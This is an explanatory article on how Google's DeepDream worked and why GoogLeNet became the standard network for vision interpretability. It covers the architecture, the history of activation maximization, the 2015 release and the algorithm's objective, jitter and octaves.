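# DeepDream and how GoogLeNet became the default network for visualization research

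## GoogLeNet and the idea of optimizing an image

DeepDream is a technique for changing a picture, a little at a time, so that part of a trained neural network responds to it more strongly. In June 2015, three Google engineers published the first DeepDream images, made with a network called GoogLeNet. Google had built GoogLeNet to recognize objects in photographs and won a contest with it in 2014. Researchers later used it for most of their work on vision interpretability, the study of what the parts of an image-recognizing network compute. The same architecture is named InceptionV1 in many tools.

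The idea behind DeepDream is older than GoogLeNet: leave the network alone and alter the picture. Following it takes some vocabulary.

### How an image classifier works

A computer stores a color photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers at each pixel for red, green and blue. GoogLeNet takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input is 150,528 numbers. It outputs 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, a dataset of labeled photographs. The classes are specific enough to separate Siberian huskies from Eskimo dogs. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

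The network does its arithmetic in layers, each computing new numbers from those in the layer before it. In a convolutional network, most layers consist of small filters. A 3×3 filter multiplies each number in a patch of the grid by a weight and adds up the products. It repeats this calculation with the same weights across the whole grid. The results form a new grid, with large numbers where the patch matched the pattern in the weights. GoogLeNet then sets every negative number to zero, an operation called ReLU.

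Applying one filter at every position produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers called activations. In papers, "neuron" or "unit" often means a channel. A layer has many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input, so a 3×3 filter applied to 192 channels has 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the grid, usually by keeping only the largest number in each small window.

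A training program sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs labeled photographs through the network, measures how wrong the scores are, and adjusts the weights. To find the direction of the adjustment, it computes a gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight alone went up slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with more photographs.

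The same calculation, carried one step further back, gives a gradient for the pixels. If raising the red value of one pixel by 0.1 raises a channel's activation by 0.02, the gradient's entry for that red value is 0.2. DeepDream and related methods depend on these numbers, which ordinary training doesn't use.

### What Google built for the 2014 contest

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training photographs and 100,000 test photographs. It ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won in 2012 with 16.4% when trained on the contest's data alone. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described the network that won two years later in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Their team name was "GoogLeNet", a reference to Yann LeCun's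 early network LeNet, and "Inception" was their code name for the wider family of designs.

GoogLeNet's designers wanted accuracy, but they limited most of their models to 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image so that the network would be of practical use and not "a purely academic curiosity". The layer-by-layer operation counts they list for GoogLeNet add up to 1,502 million, so it reached the limit. Making every layer wider would have quickly exceeded it, because doubling the filters in two consecutive convolutional layers quadruples the computation in the second.

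GoogLeNet is 22 layers deep, counting only layers that have weights. Three ordinary convolutional layers come first. Nine inception modules follow, each two layers deep, and a final layer produces the 1,000 scores. The grid shrinks from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7 while the number of channels grows from 3 to 1,024, so the network ends up with many detectors but only a coarse record of where in the picture each one responded.

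The designers worried that the gradient would fade before it reached the early layers of such a deep network, so they attached two small auxiliary classifiers partway up, at modules 4a and 4d. Each predicts the same 1,000 classes as the main classifier, and its error is added to the main error during training with a weight of 0.3. Both are removed after training. In the later conference version of the paper, Szegedy and colleagues estimated the benefit at around 0.5% and added that one auxiliary classifier would have achieved it. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) removed the lower classifier without any loss of quality and called the original reasoning "most likely misplaced".

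GoogLeNet seems to have about nine times fewer parameters (learned numbers, nearly all of them weights) than AlexNet, although the most quoted number about it is 12 times fewer. AlexNet has 60 million, so a factor of 12 would require GoogLeNet to have 5 million, the number given in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture*. But the layer-by-layer counts in the 2014 paper add up to about 7 million. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, lists 6.999 million for its copy, and a 2018 survey, *The History Began from AlexNet*, also gives 7 million. Even with 7 million parameters, GoogLeNet is small for its accuracy.

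GoogLeNet won the contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, ahead of 7.32% for the runner-up, VGG. It achieved this by averaging the predictions of seven networks, each run on 144 differently cropped versions of every image. Szegedy and colleagues also reported that a single network had an error of 7.89% on the validation images with 144 crops and 10.07% with one. Anyone who downloads GoogLeNet to visualize it gets a single network, so 10.07% is the fairer figure for the network being studied.

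### One inception module in numbers

Most convolutional networks before GoogLeNet used one filter size per layer. An inception module applies several sizes in parallel to the same input and stacks the resulting channels. A 1×1 filter covers a single position and only mixes its channels, while 3×3 and 5×5 filters also cover neighboring positions. A fourth branch applies max pooling. Szegedy and colleagues based this layout on a theoretical result about sparse networks, in which each unit connects to few others. They approximated the sparse structure with dense filters because computers process those much faster. They acknowledged that the theory might explain little of the network's success.

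Large filters need many weights. The number of weights in a convolution is input channels × output channels × filter area, and a 5×5 filter has an area of 25. GoogLeNet puts a 1×1 convolution before the larger ones to reduce their number of input channels. Module 3a, the first of the nine, is an example. It receives 192 channels on a 28×28 grid.

| Branch of module 3a | Steps | Weights | Channels out |
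|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 192 → 64 | 12,288 | 64 |
| 3×3 | 192 → 96 by 1×1, then 96 → 128 by 3×3 | 18,432 + 110,592 | 128 |
| 5×5 | 192 → 16 by 1×1, then 16 → 32 by 5×5 | 3,072 + 12,800 | 32 |
| Pooling | 3×3 max pooling, then 192 → 32 by 1×1 | 6,144 | 32 |
| Whole module | | 163,328 | 256 |

Without the reductions, the 3×3 branch would need 192 × 128 × 9 = 221,184 weights and the 5×5 branch 192 × 32 × 25 = 153,600, for a total of 374,784. The reductions lower that total to 144,896. The 5×5 branch shrinks the most, almost tenfold, but its filters can use only the information that fits through 16 channels. The designers assumed that a short list of numbers can still hold a good deal of information about a patch of an image.

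The 1×1 convolution after the pooling step instead limits the number of channels the module outputs. Pooling leaves the number of channels unchanged, so without this convolution the module would output 64 + 128 + 32 + 192 = 416 channels, and the total would grow with every later module.

These numbers agree with the paper's table, which gives 64, 128, 32 and 32 output channels for module 3a, reductions to 96 and 16, and a total of 256. The table lists "159K" parameters for the module, which matches 163,328 if K stands for 1,024. Each weight is used in one multiplication at each of the 784 grid positions, and 163,328 × 784 is about 128 million, which matches the table's operation count.

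### What the layers are called

GoogLeNet's layers have two naming schemes, and code written for one will not work with the other. The older scheme comes from the version for Caffe, a deep learning framework. Yangqing Jia, one of GoogLeNet's designers, created Caffe, according to the Berkeley AI research group (BAIR). The newer scheme comes from a version for TensorFlow, Google's framework, and Lucid, a library for visualizing networks, uses it.

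| Caffe | TensorFlow and Lucid | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| inception_3a | mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 |
| inception_3b | mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 |
| inception_4a | mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 |
| inception_4b | mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 |
| inception_4c | mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 |
| inception_4d | mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 |
| inception_4e | mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 |
| inception_5a | mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 |
| inception_5b | mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 |

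In Lucid, the three convolutional layers before the modules are named conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Names ending in "_pre_relu" refer to the values before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

In Caffe, each piece of a module also has its own name. The definition file hosted by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, has entries such as inception_3a/3x3_reduce for the reduction to 96 channels and inception_3a/output for the finished stack. The stack is always in the order 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling, so in module 3a channels 0 to 63 come from the 1×1 branch, 64 to 191 from the 3×3 branch, 192 to 223 from the 5×5 branch and the rest from pooling.

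### Two later inventions that GoogLeNet lacks

Image networks changed a good deal in 2015, and two of that year's additions matter for comparing GoogLeNet with its successors.

Batch normalization rescales activations during training. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) compute each channel's mean and standard deviation over a small batch of training images, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The network multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so training can undo the rescaling where it does harm. With this and some accompanying changes to the training, a modified Inception network reached the original network's accuracy in one-fourteenth as many steps.

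The original GoogLeNet came out months before batch normalization and doesn't use it. Instead, it uses an older operation, local response normalization, at two points near the input. This operation scales each activation according to those of neighboring channels. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) mistakenly lists batch normalization among GoogLeNet's components, while *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) correctly treats it as a later modification.

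A residual connection is a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output. If a group of layers computes F(x) from an input x, the network passes on F(x) + x. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced these connections because, beyond a certain depth, extra layers made networks worse even on their training data. A plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of validation images wrong on the first guess, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. An ensemble of much deeper residual networks, or ResNets, won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, a year after GoogLeNet won.

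An inception module places the outputs of its parallel branches side by side as separate channels. Unlike a residual block, it doesn't add them together, and none of its branches carries the input through unchanged. The two designs are easy to confuse because both have parallel paths that meet again, and He and colleagues describe one of the inception module's branches as a shortcut. The differences alone don't show whether GoogLeNet is easier to interpret than a ResNet.

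### Activation maximization before 2015

The obvious way to find out what one channel in the middle of such a network detects is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the channel most. But photographs contain many things at once. If the top twenty all show dogs on lawns, the channel may respond to dogs or to grass. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, later gave this as the main reason for constructing an image instead, because doing so separates what causes the response from what merely accompanies it.

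Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed the construction and named it activation maximization. They treated it as an optimization problem:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image, θ is the network's weights and h is the activation of the chosen unit. The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values at ρ, because otherwise increasing the contrast would often be enough to raise the activation. The procedure uses gradients as training does, but it changes the pixels and leaves the trained weights fixed. It starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of h with respect to each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises h, rescales the pixel values to size ρ, and repeats until h stops growing.

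The networks of 2009 were small, and so were the images, which were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. The method worked better than its inventors had expected. From nine different random starts it mostly arrived at the same pattern, and some units in the third layer responded to shapes like digits or corners. When Erhan and colleagues tried patches of 20 by 20, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. They suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple, but hoped that convolutional networks would make it work on larger images. Dumitru Erhan helped design GoogLeNet five years later.

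Four years after the first paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried the method on a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, as far as they knew for the first time. Their network resembled AlexNet, and they maximized the score of a whole class, such as a breed of dog, in the final layer. In place of a fixed size they used a penalty. They looked for the image I that makes

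S(I) − λ‖I‖²

as large as possible, where S is the class score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how much large values cost. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result at the end.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw class score rather than the softmax probability, because a class can also become more probable when the scores of the other classes fall. Maximizing the probability may therefore make the picture look less like the other classes instead of more like the chosen one. They also tried maximizing the probability and found the pictures less distinct.

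The images they published show recognizable parts of the class, with several aspects of an object in one frame, but nobody would take them for photographs. Activation maximization in this plain form often produced something close to noise, because the formula rewards a high score and small pixel values, and nothing in it favors pictures that look natural. Shuffling all the pixels of an image would not change the penalty on large pixel values. With 150,528 numbers to adjust, there are enormously many ways to raise an activation, and most of the resulting images look like static to a person.

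Researchers were looking for more constraints that would help the optimizer produce recognizable images. In June 2015, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* introduced several, because earlier versions of the idea had "produced less recognizable images". Google's engineers published DeepDream, which usually starts from a photograph, the same month.

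## What Google published in 2015 and why it used GoogLeNet

Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer, devised DeepDream outside his main job. He had studied computer science in St. Petersburg and worked on marine-training simulators before he joined Google's Zurich office in 2014. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, which draws on an interview with Mordvintsev, Google assigned him to SafeSearch, the team that keeps spam and pornography out of search results. He studied neural networks under a company policy that let engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects.

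### From AlexNet to the first DeepDream images

Mordvintsev started with AlexNet, which he used from January 2015 to generate a series of pictures with titles such as "1000 classes #3". These pictures lacked resolution and fine detail, according to *COLLECTOR’S CHOICE*, a profile by Kate Vass Galerie, which has sold his prints.

Mordvintsev also followed work from Oxford on a method called inversion. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) later covered the method in detail. Inversion records a layer's activations for a photograph, then searches for a natural-looking image that produces the same activations. Anything missing from the reconstruction is information the layer discarded. Mordvintsev changed the search to increase the layer's activations instead of matching them, so the picture moved away from the photograph and toward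 whatever the layer had faintly detected in it.

Erhan and colleagues had already left a network's connections fixed and changed the image in 2009, and inversion does this too, so Miller gives Mordvintsev too much credit by attributing the idea to him. Mordvintsev told Bauman (2025), in *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, that his contribution was "quite small" and that he had taken things specialists had already proven and put them in a form the public could use.

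The invention is usually dated to the night of May 18, 2015. In Miller's version, Mordvintsev woke just after midnight, thought he had heard an intruder, checked the terrace door and then sat down to program. In Bailey's *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (2019), Mordvintsev says he woke from a nightmare and started at 2:00 a.m. He was trying to increase the resolution of a real image by making a network add detail. It did add details, "but not the ones I expected". Bailey also published an early image, *Custard Apple*, dated May 16. Unless that date is wrong, some version of the method was working two days before the usual date.

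One of the first inputs was the kitten's half of a picture of a kitten and a beagle. In the resulting image, the kitten had two pairs of eyes on its head, another pair on its haunches and dog-like features all over its body. Mordvintsev posted several images on an internal Google site that night, and colleagues in California, where it was still afternoon, shared them with each other.

### The post of June 18

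One image appeared on Reddit in June, before Google had explained anything. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he remembered seeing the "strange creature" before anyone knew how it was made. moonmilk (2015) called it "that image of melting squirrels" in *teaching the machine to hallucinate*, on the discussion site MetaFilter.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published the explanation in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. Christopher Olah was then a software engineering intern, and Mike Tyka was a software engineer. The post is dated June 18, but several accounts give June 17, and moonmilk's thread about it began at 10:55 that evening. Time zones probably account for the difference.

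The three began by saying that "we actually understand surprisingly little of why certain models work and others don't". They then presented two kinds of picture. To make the first kind, they started from random noise and used activation maximization on a class, such as "banana". They acknowledged that this works badly unless the image is also constrained to have statistics like those of photographs, in which neighboring pixels tend to be similar. They were surprised that a network trained only to tell classes apart had learned much of what it takes to generate pictures of them.

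The class images also helped check what a network had learned. A network should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its color and size don't matter. An image optimized for "fork" gives some idea of whether it has. In the best-known example, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells that had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and wrote that visualization could help correct such training mishaps.

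The dumbbell images are good evidence that arms raised the network's dumbbell score, but weaker evidence that the network would fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor, because the optimizer adds anything that raises the score, even slightly. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report testing the network on dumbbells without arms, or retraining it.

For the second kind of picture, they gave the network a photograph, picked a layer rather than a class, and amplified whatever that layer had detected. This method is now known as DeepDream. They summed it up as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a patch of cloud slightly activates channels that respond to birds, a small change to the pixels increases those activations. The next change then pushes the patch further in the same direction, and eventually a detailed bird appears in the sky.

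The team chose examples to give a qualitative sense of how abstract each layer's features were, and took no measurements. Amplifying an early layer covered a photograph of antelopes and a painting by Georges Seurat with strokes and simple ornaments, because early layers respond to edges and their orientations. Amplifying a later layer filled a cloudy sky with animals, including four hybrids the team labeled "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". The results also depended on the input. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared on leaves.

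In the last set of examples, the Google team ran the method repeatedly on its own output, zooming in a little each time. They could start from random noise, so that nothing in the final scene came from a photograph. They called these scenes neural net "dreams" and made them with a GoogLeNet that MIT researchers had trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet.

Mordvintsev and colleagues first wrote that the techniques help people understand how networks classify, improve network design and check what the networks have learned. They then wondered whether neural networks might become a tool for artists.

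Vincent Vanhoucke, one of GoogLeNet's designers, went further in a comment on the post, saying he had never understood why people called neural networks black boxes when anyone could follow the gradients to see what a network responds to. Readers discussed this on the technology forum Hacker News, in a thread started by neurologic (2015), *Inceptionism*. One objected that a single input and its output reveal little about a function, just as knowing that the cosine has a maximum at cos(0) = 1 doesn't tell anyone what the cosine is. The objection applies to every picture in the post, since each is a single image that produces a strong response and doesn't show how the network responds to other images.

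Another reader suggested that the animals were deformed because the network never needed to learn how many legs a dog should have. A classifier only has to tell dogs from other objects, and every dog in its training photographs already had the right number of legs in the right places.

### The code release of July 1

Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code, which they presented in *DeepDream* as a response to questions from programmers and artists. It was a notebook, a document that combines explanations with runnable code. Users could supply a picture, choose a layer, and set the number of iterations and the amount of zoom. The team still described a tool for understanding networks, as they had in June, but they now also invited readers to make their own images and tag them #deepdream.

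The team gave the method two names in two weeks. In June they called it "Inceptionism", which they said referred to the Inception architecture. They didn't explain "DeepDream", the name that stuck, but it presumably combines the "dreams" of the first post with the "deep" of deep learning.

### Why GoogLeNet

Neither post by Mordvintsev and colleagues gives a reason for using GoogLeNet, so the reasons have to be inferred. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, introduces it in one sentence, as a GoogLeNet model trained on ImageNet. The notebook then invites readers to try other models from Caffe's model zoo, its public collection of trained networks, and recommends the MIT places network, which had produced many of the pictures in the June post. The July announcement also mentioned that "different pre-trained networks can be plugged in". So the team treated GoogLeNet as a starting point.

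The most obvious reason Google used GoogLeNet is that it was the company's own network. Mordvintsev and colleagues described the network that produced the dumbbell images as one "we designed", and Vanhoucke wrote that people in his office had made giant posters of the pictures. The network's designers clearly knew about the project and liked it.

GoogLeNet was also free and ready to use. Sergio Guadarrama had trained a copy "almost exactly as described" in the 2014 paper. BAIR distributed it with Caffe, and users could download it with one command. BVLC, the Berkeley center the bundled models are named after, had opened them to unrestricted use on January 7, 2015. Before Google had released any code, a reader in the Hacker News thread doubted that one person without Google's computers and data could reproduce the pictures. Another replied that it was "very possible" and pointed to the GoogLeNet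 in Caffe.

Yangqing Jia created Caffe and helped design GoogLeNet, which may help explain why a good copy of GoogLeNet came with Caffe so soon. But Guadarrama trained that copy, and there is no sign that Jia had a part in DeepDream.

Free availability can't be the whole reason, because AlexNet was also free. Caffe came with two versions of it, and Caffe's tutorial on looking inside a network, *filter visualization*, used one of them. Mordvintsev had used AlexNet a few months earlier, and he most likely switched because GoogLeNet gave better pictures. It was the newest classifier in the Caffe bundle and much more accurate than AlexNet, and his AlexNet pictures had lacked detail. But he was also improving the algorithm over the same months. Kate Vass Galerie's *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev* describes several steps between the January pictures and the final method, so nobody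 can tell from the published images how much of the improvement came from the network.

### Other visualization tools of 2015

DeepDream had a serious rival that summer, the *Deep Visualization Toolbox* (Yosinski, 2015), which was built on a different network. Yosinski and Lipson's *Playing with Convnets* describes a forerunner that Jason Yosinski showed at a 2014 conference, where visitors stood in front of a camera and watched a network's activations change. Yosinski then turned the idea into software that anyone could install. He created its public repository on April 25, more than three weeks before Mordvintsev's night of programming. The accompanying paper, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, is dated June 22, four days after Google's post.

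The toolbox was better for research. A user could select any channel and see, side by side, its response to the live video, the nine training images that activated it most, and images optimized to activate it. Yosinski and his coauthors combined four constraints to produce the optimized images. At intervals, their program shrank all the pixel values, blurred the picture, zeroed faint pixels, and zeroed the pixels that contributed least to the activation.

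They used this to find out what particular channels responded to, which Google's posts had not attempted. One channel in the fifth layer responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Another responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers. The nine training images that activated it most contained no flowers, so anyone who looked only at those would have missed the second response. The optimized images partly showed it.

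The toolbox's default network was almost identical to AlexNet. Yosinski also supplied a script for downloading GoogLeNet, but the precomputed images covered only the default network. Finding each channel's top nine images among the 1.3 million training images had taken 40 hours, and anyone who wanted the same for GoogLeNet had to run the search themselves.

Both tools were free and ran on Caffe. DeepDream spread several times as far, judging by Hacker News and by the two repositories' counts of GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) and forks (users' own copies of the code). The DeepDream counts come from the GitHub page for Mordvintsev, Tyka and Olah's *deepdream* (2015).

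| | DeepDream | Deep Visualization Toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Default network | GoogLeNet | Near-copy of AlexNet |
| Repository created | July 1, 2015 | April 25, 2015 |
| GitHub stars | 13,226 (January 2025) | 3,975 (February 2024) |
| GitHub forks | 3,203 (January 2025) | 931 (February 2024) |
| Hacker News points | 797 (thread of June 18) | 139 (thread of July 8) |

The GitHub star counts were taken eleven months apart, but that hardly explains a threefold difference, because both projects were already old by then. The counts measure attention, though, and many people who starred DeepDream probably wanted strange pictures and had no interest in studying networks.

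A third attempt in 2015 came from outside the field. Rhizome, a digital art organization, reported that Adam Harvey, Mike Krieger and Trevor Paglen had reverse engineered a vision system at its conference to produce the system's typical "goldfish". They got an orange blur on a blank background.

### How the pictures and the code spread

The June post drew 2,324 comments, according to KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google’s Neural Net*, and Kate Vass Galerie counts more than 100 press articles within days. After July 1 people could make the pictures themselves, but they had to install Caffe, which Klingemann called "a very painful hurdle". Popular Science's *Now You Can Turn Your Photos Into Computerized Nightmares With ‘Deep Dream’* reported in July on websites that spared people the installation by running the code on any photograph they uploaded. KQED described one that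 let visitors set how long the process ran by choosing "a nap" or "a night's sleep".

Programmers who built on the code mostly kept its network. On July 6, five days after the release, PyImageSearch's *bat-country* (2015) offered a simpler package for making the pictures. Its instructions included downloading "the GoogLeNet model which Google used in their blog post". DeepDraw, a program by matsiyatzy for drawing ImageNet classes, started from the DeepDream code and needed the same download. A walkthrough from July 29, *Caffe brew your first DNN* (2015), warned that the notebook would fail unless the user downloaded GoogLeNet separately. These programmers didn't have to compare networks because the working example they copied already used GoogLeNet.

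Some people accepted the invitation to use other networks. *Investigation of Different Nets and Layers*, a page hosted by the KTH university in Stockholm, shows DeepDream pictures from two copies of GoogLeNet and three of AlexNet, with training sets that included places and flowers. Klingemann trained his own networks to get away from what he called "PuppySlug territory". One of them, trained on album covers with skulls as a category, tended to turn any face into a skull.

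The dogs in DeepDream's pictures come from ImageNet, where about 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. The organizers of the ImageNet contest chose dog breeds in 2012 for a new test of fine distinctions. Mordvintsev and colleagues had given a more general explanation for the animals in the clouds, which was that the network had trained mostly on images of animals. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) adds that people are rare in the pictures because only three classes are of people, one of them scuba divers. The essay also suggests that DeepDream may have become famous because of the dogs. Networks trained on cars or places produced interesting but less disturbing pictures, so if the organizers had chosen a different subject in 2012, the method might have interested only specialists. This can't be tested, but it fits the way the public reacted.

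Artists started using the code immediately. Google Research's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* names Memo Akten, Gene Kogan and Kyle McDonald among the first. In 2016 the Gray Area Foundation in San Francisco held an exhibition, *DeepDream: The Art of Neural Networks*, with work by Mordvintsev, Tyka, Akten and others.

Bailey remembers DeepDream pictures filling social media "for a month or so" and then vanishing, and he thought that sharing the code had used up the style. Mordvintsev disagreed. Several people had told him that DeepDream brought them into machine learning, and some had chosen their doctoral research because of it. He also told Bailey that he had gone back to the same network more recently and found "a beautiful universe of patterns" by being more selective about what he amplified.

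## How to make a DeepDream image

Google's notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, released in July 2015, makes a DeepDream image with two short functions. make_step changes the picture slightly, and deepdream calls make_step repeatedly at increasing image sizes. The user only has to supply a photograph, because every setting has a default. The default layer is inception_4c/output, the output of the fifth of GoogLeNet's nine inception modules.

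The original code by Mordvintsev and colleagues is hard to run today. It uses Python 2, which most current software no longer supports, and Google made the repository read-only in December 2023. Google also wrote a TensorFlow version, and izgzhen (2018) posted a copy of it as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. The newer versions use the same method but differ in details.

### What happens in one step

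Before the first step, the code loads GoogLeNet and switches on an option called force_backward. Caffe normally computes only the gradients that training needs, and this option makes it continue back to the pixels. Each call of make_step then does the following:

1. Shift the picture by a random distance, up to 32 pixels horizontally and up to 32 vertically.
2. Run it forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
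3. Set the objective, which fixes how hard to push each activation in that layer.
4. Send those pushes back through the layers to get a gradient for every pixel.
5. Scale the gradient to a standard size and add it to the picture.
6. Undo the shift and clip the pixel values to the range a screen can show.

The picture can differ in size from GoogLeNet's usual 224 by 224 pixels because a filter can slide across a grid of any size. Only the final classification needs a fixed size, and the code stops before that, at the chosen layer.

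### The objective

DeepDream makes the activations of a whole layer larger, and it favors those that are already large. If the activations are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the objective is half the sum of their squares:

L = ½ (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

The gradient of L with respect to any one activation is the activation itself:

∂L/∂aᵢ = aᵢ

So step 3 takes a single line of code, which copies the activations into the place where Caffe expects their gradients.

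Mordvintsev and colleagues described the goal as maximizing the L2 norm, which is the length of the list of activations, or √(a₁² + a₂² + …). Its gradient with respect to each activation aᵢ is aᵢ divided by the length. This division scales every push by the same factor, which step 5 cancels, so maximizing the length, its square or half its square produces the same picture. This is why *Feature Visualization* can write the DeepDream objective as the layer squared.

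Suppose a layer has only two active detectors, with activations of 3 and 1. The objective L is half the sum of the squared activations, so it equals ½ (9 + 1) = 5. The gradient of L with respect to each activation equals the activation itself, so it is three times as large for the stronger detector. If the objective were the plain sum of the activations, both gradients would be 1.

The difference matters most where two detectors compete for the same pixels. The gradient for a pixel x adds up the effects on all the activations, each multiplied by its push:

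∂L/∂x = a₁ · ∂a₁/∂x + a₂ · ∂a₂/∂x + …

Say the first detector responds to fur and has an activation of 3, and the second responds to feathers and has an activation of 1. Brightening a certain pixel by one level raises the first activation by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The pixel's gradient is 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the code brightens it. Once the pixel is five levels brighter, the activations are 3.5 and 0.5 and the gradient is 0.3. After another five levels, the activations are 4 and 0 and the gradient is 0.4, twice its starting value. If the code maximized the plain sum of the activations instead, the gradient would be 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and the pixel would not change.

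This is the feedback loop that turned a patch of cloud into a bird in Google's June post. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016), which used DeepDream on GoogLeNet to study how images can blend, describes the same effect, in which the most strongly activated nodes tend to become even more active. DeepDream does not directly increase activations that are zero. Many activations in the default layer are zero because it comes after ReLU, so DeepDream can amplify only what the layer has at least faintly detected.

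### The size of a step

The raw gradient shows which way to change each pixel, but its size varies too much to use directly. The code divides it by its own average size. If g is the gradient for all the pixels, the new picture is

x + 1.5 · g / mean(|g|)

If a picture had only three numbers, with gradients of 0.002, −0.001 and 0.003, the average size of the gradients would be 0.002. The code would multiply each gradient by 1.5 / 0.002 = 750 and change the numbers by 1.5, −0.75 and 2.25. The average size of the changes is 1.5 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, whatever the size of the original gradients.

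Without this normalization, a step size that works for one layer could leave the picture unchanged at another or ruin it in a single step. According to a comment in the notebook that izgzhen copied, the same step size should work for different layers and networks. The feedback loop is another reason to normalize, because the pushes are equal to the activations and grow as the picture changes, so unscaled steps would tend to keep growing too.

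Clipping keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. The code stores pixels with ImageNet's average color subtracted, so the limits on the stored values differ by color. The average for blue is 104, for example, so a stored blue value has to stay between −104 and 151. Without clipping, the optimizer can raise activations with values that no screen can display, and the viewer sees a different picture from the one the network is responding to.

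Clipping is the least important of the precautions. Users can switch it off, and the code then rescales the contrast before showing the picture. Google's TensorFlow version clips only when it displays the result, not between steps.

### Why the picture shifts at random

The shift, usually called jitter, moves the whole picture by a new random amount before each step and moves it back afterward. Pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

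Jitter compensates for a side effect of the way GoogLeNet shrinks its grid. By module 4c, one grid position stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels. According to *Feature Visualization*, each layer that shrinks the grid leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient during backpropagation, so some pixels change much more than their neighbors. If the image stayed still, the same pixels would get the large changes at every step and the checkerboard would build up. Jitter shifts the image by up to 32 pixels either way, so the checkerboard falls in a different place at each step and mostly averages out.

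Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter and found that it generally made images crisper, especially in activation maximization. But *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), which credits Mordvintsev and his coauthors with introducing the technique, reports that jitter doesn't fix unnatural colors or repeated fragments that fail to form a sensible whole. Both faults are easy to see in DeepDream images. Later methods dealt with more of the noise, mostly for images of single channels.

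To save memory, the TensorFlow version cuts a large picture into tiles and computes the gradient for each tile separately. Here the shifts also prevent visible seams, because they move the borders between tiles at every step.

### The default run, from small to large

The deepdream function first makes three copies of the picture, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before, and starts with the smallest. Mordvintsev and colleagues called the sizes octaves. Their example is a photograph of a cloudy sky, 575 pixels high and 1,024 wide.

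| Octave | Picture size | Grid at 4c | Steps | Later enlargement of its patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210×373 | 13×23 | 10 | 2.74 times |
| 2 | 294×522 | 18×32 | 10 | 1.96 times |
| 3 | 411×731 | 25×45 | 10 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 575×1,024 | 36×64 | 10 | none |

The whole run takes 40 steps, 10 in each of four octaves. The first three octaves together take less computation than the fourth because they have fewer pixels in total. Pixel values can change by an average of at most 10 × 1.5 = 15 levels in each octave, and about 60 over the whole run. They usually change by less because some steps partly undo earlier ones. In the last octave, the layer has 36 × 64 positions and 512 channels, so almost 1.2 million activations contribute to the objective.

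The octaves are needed because a detector covers a fixed number of pixels. The filters and pooling steps up to module 4c limit each unit there to a patch of at most 299 by 299 pixels. In the smallest octave, this patch is taller than the whole picture, so a single detector can shape an animal as tall as the picture's sky. In the largest, it covers about half the height. The smallest octave is also close in size to GoogLeNet's 224-pixel training images, and Mordvintsev and colleagues warned that large photographs might have to be shrunk before the network could detect their features.

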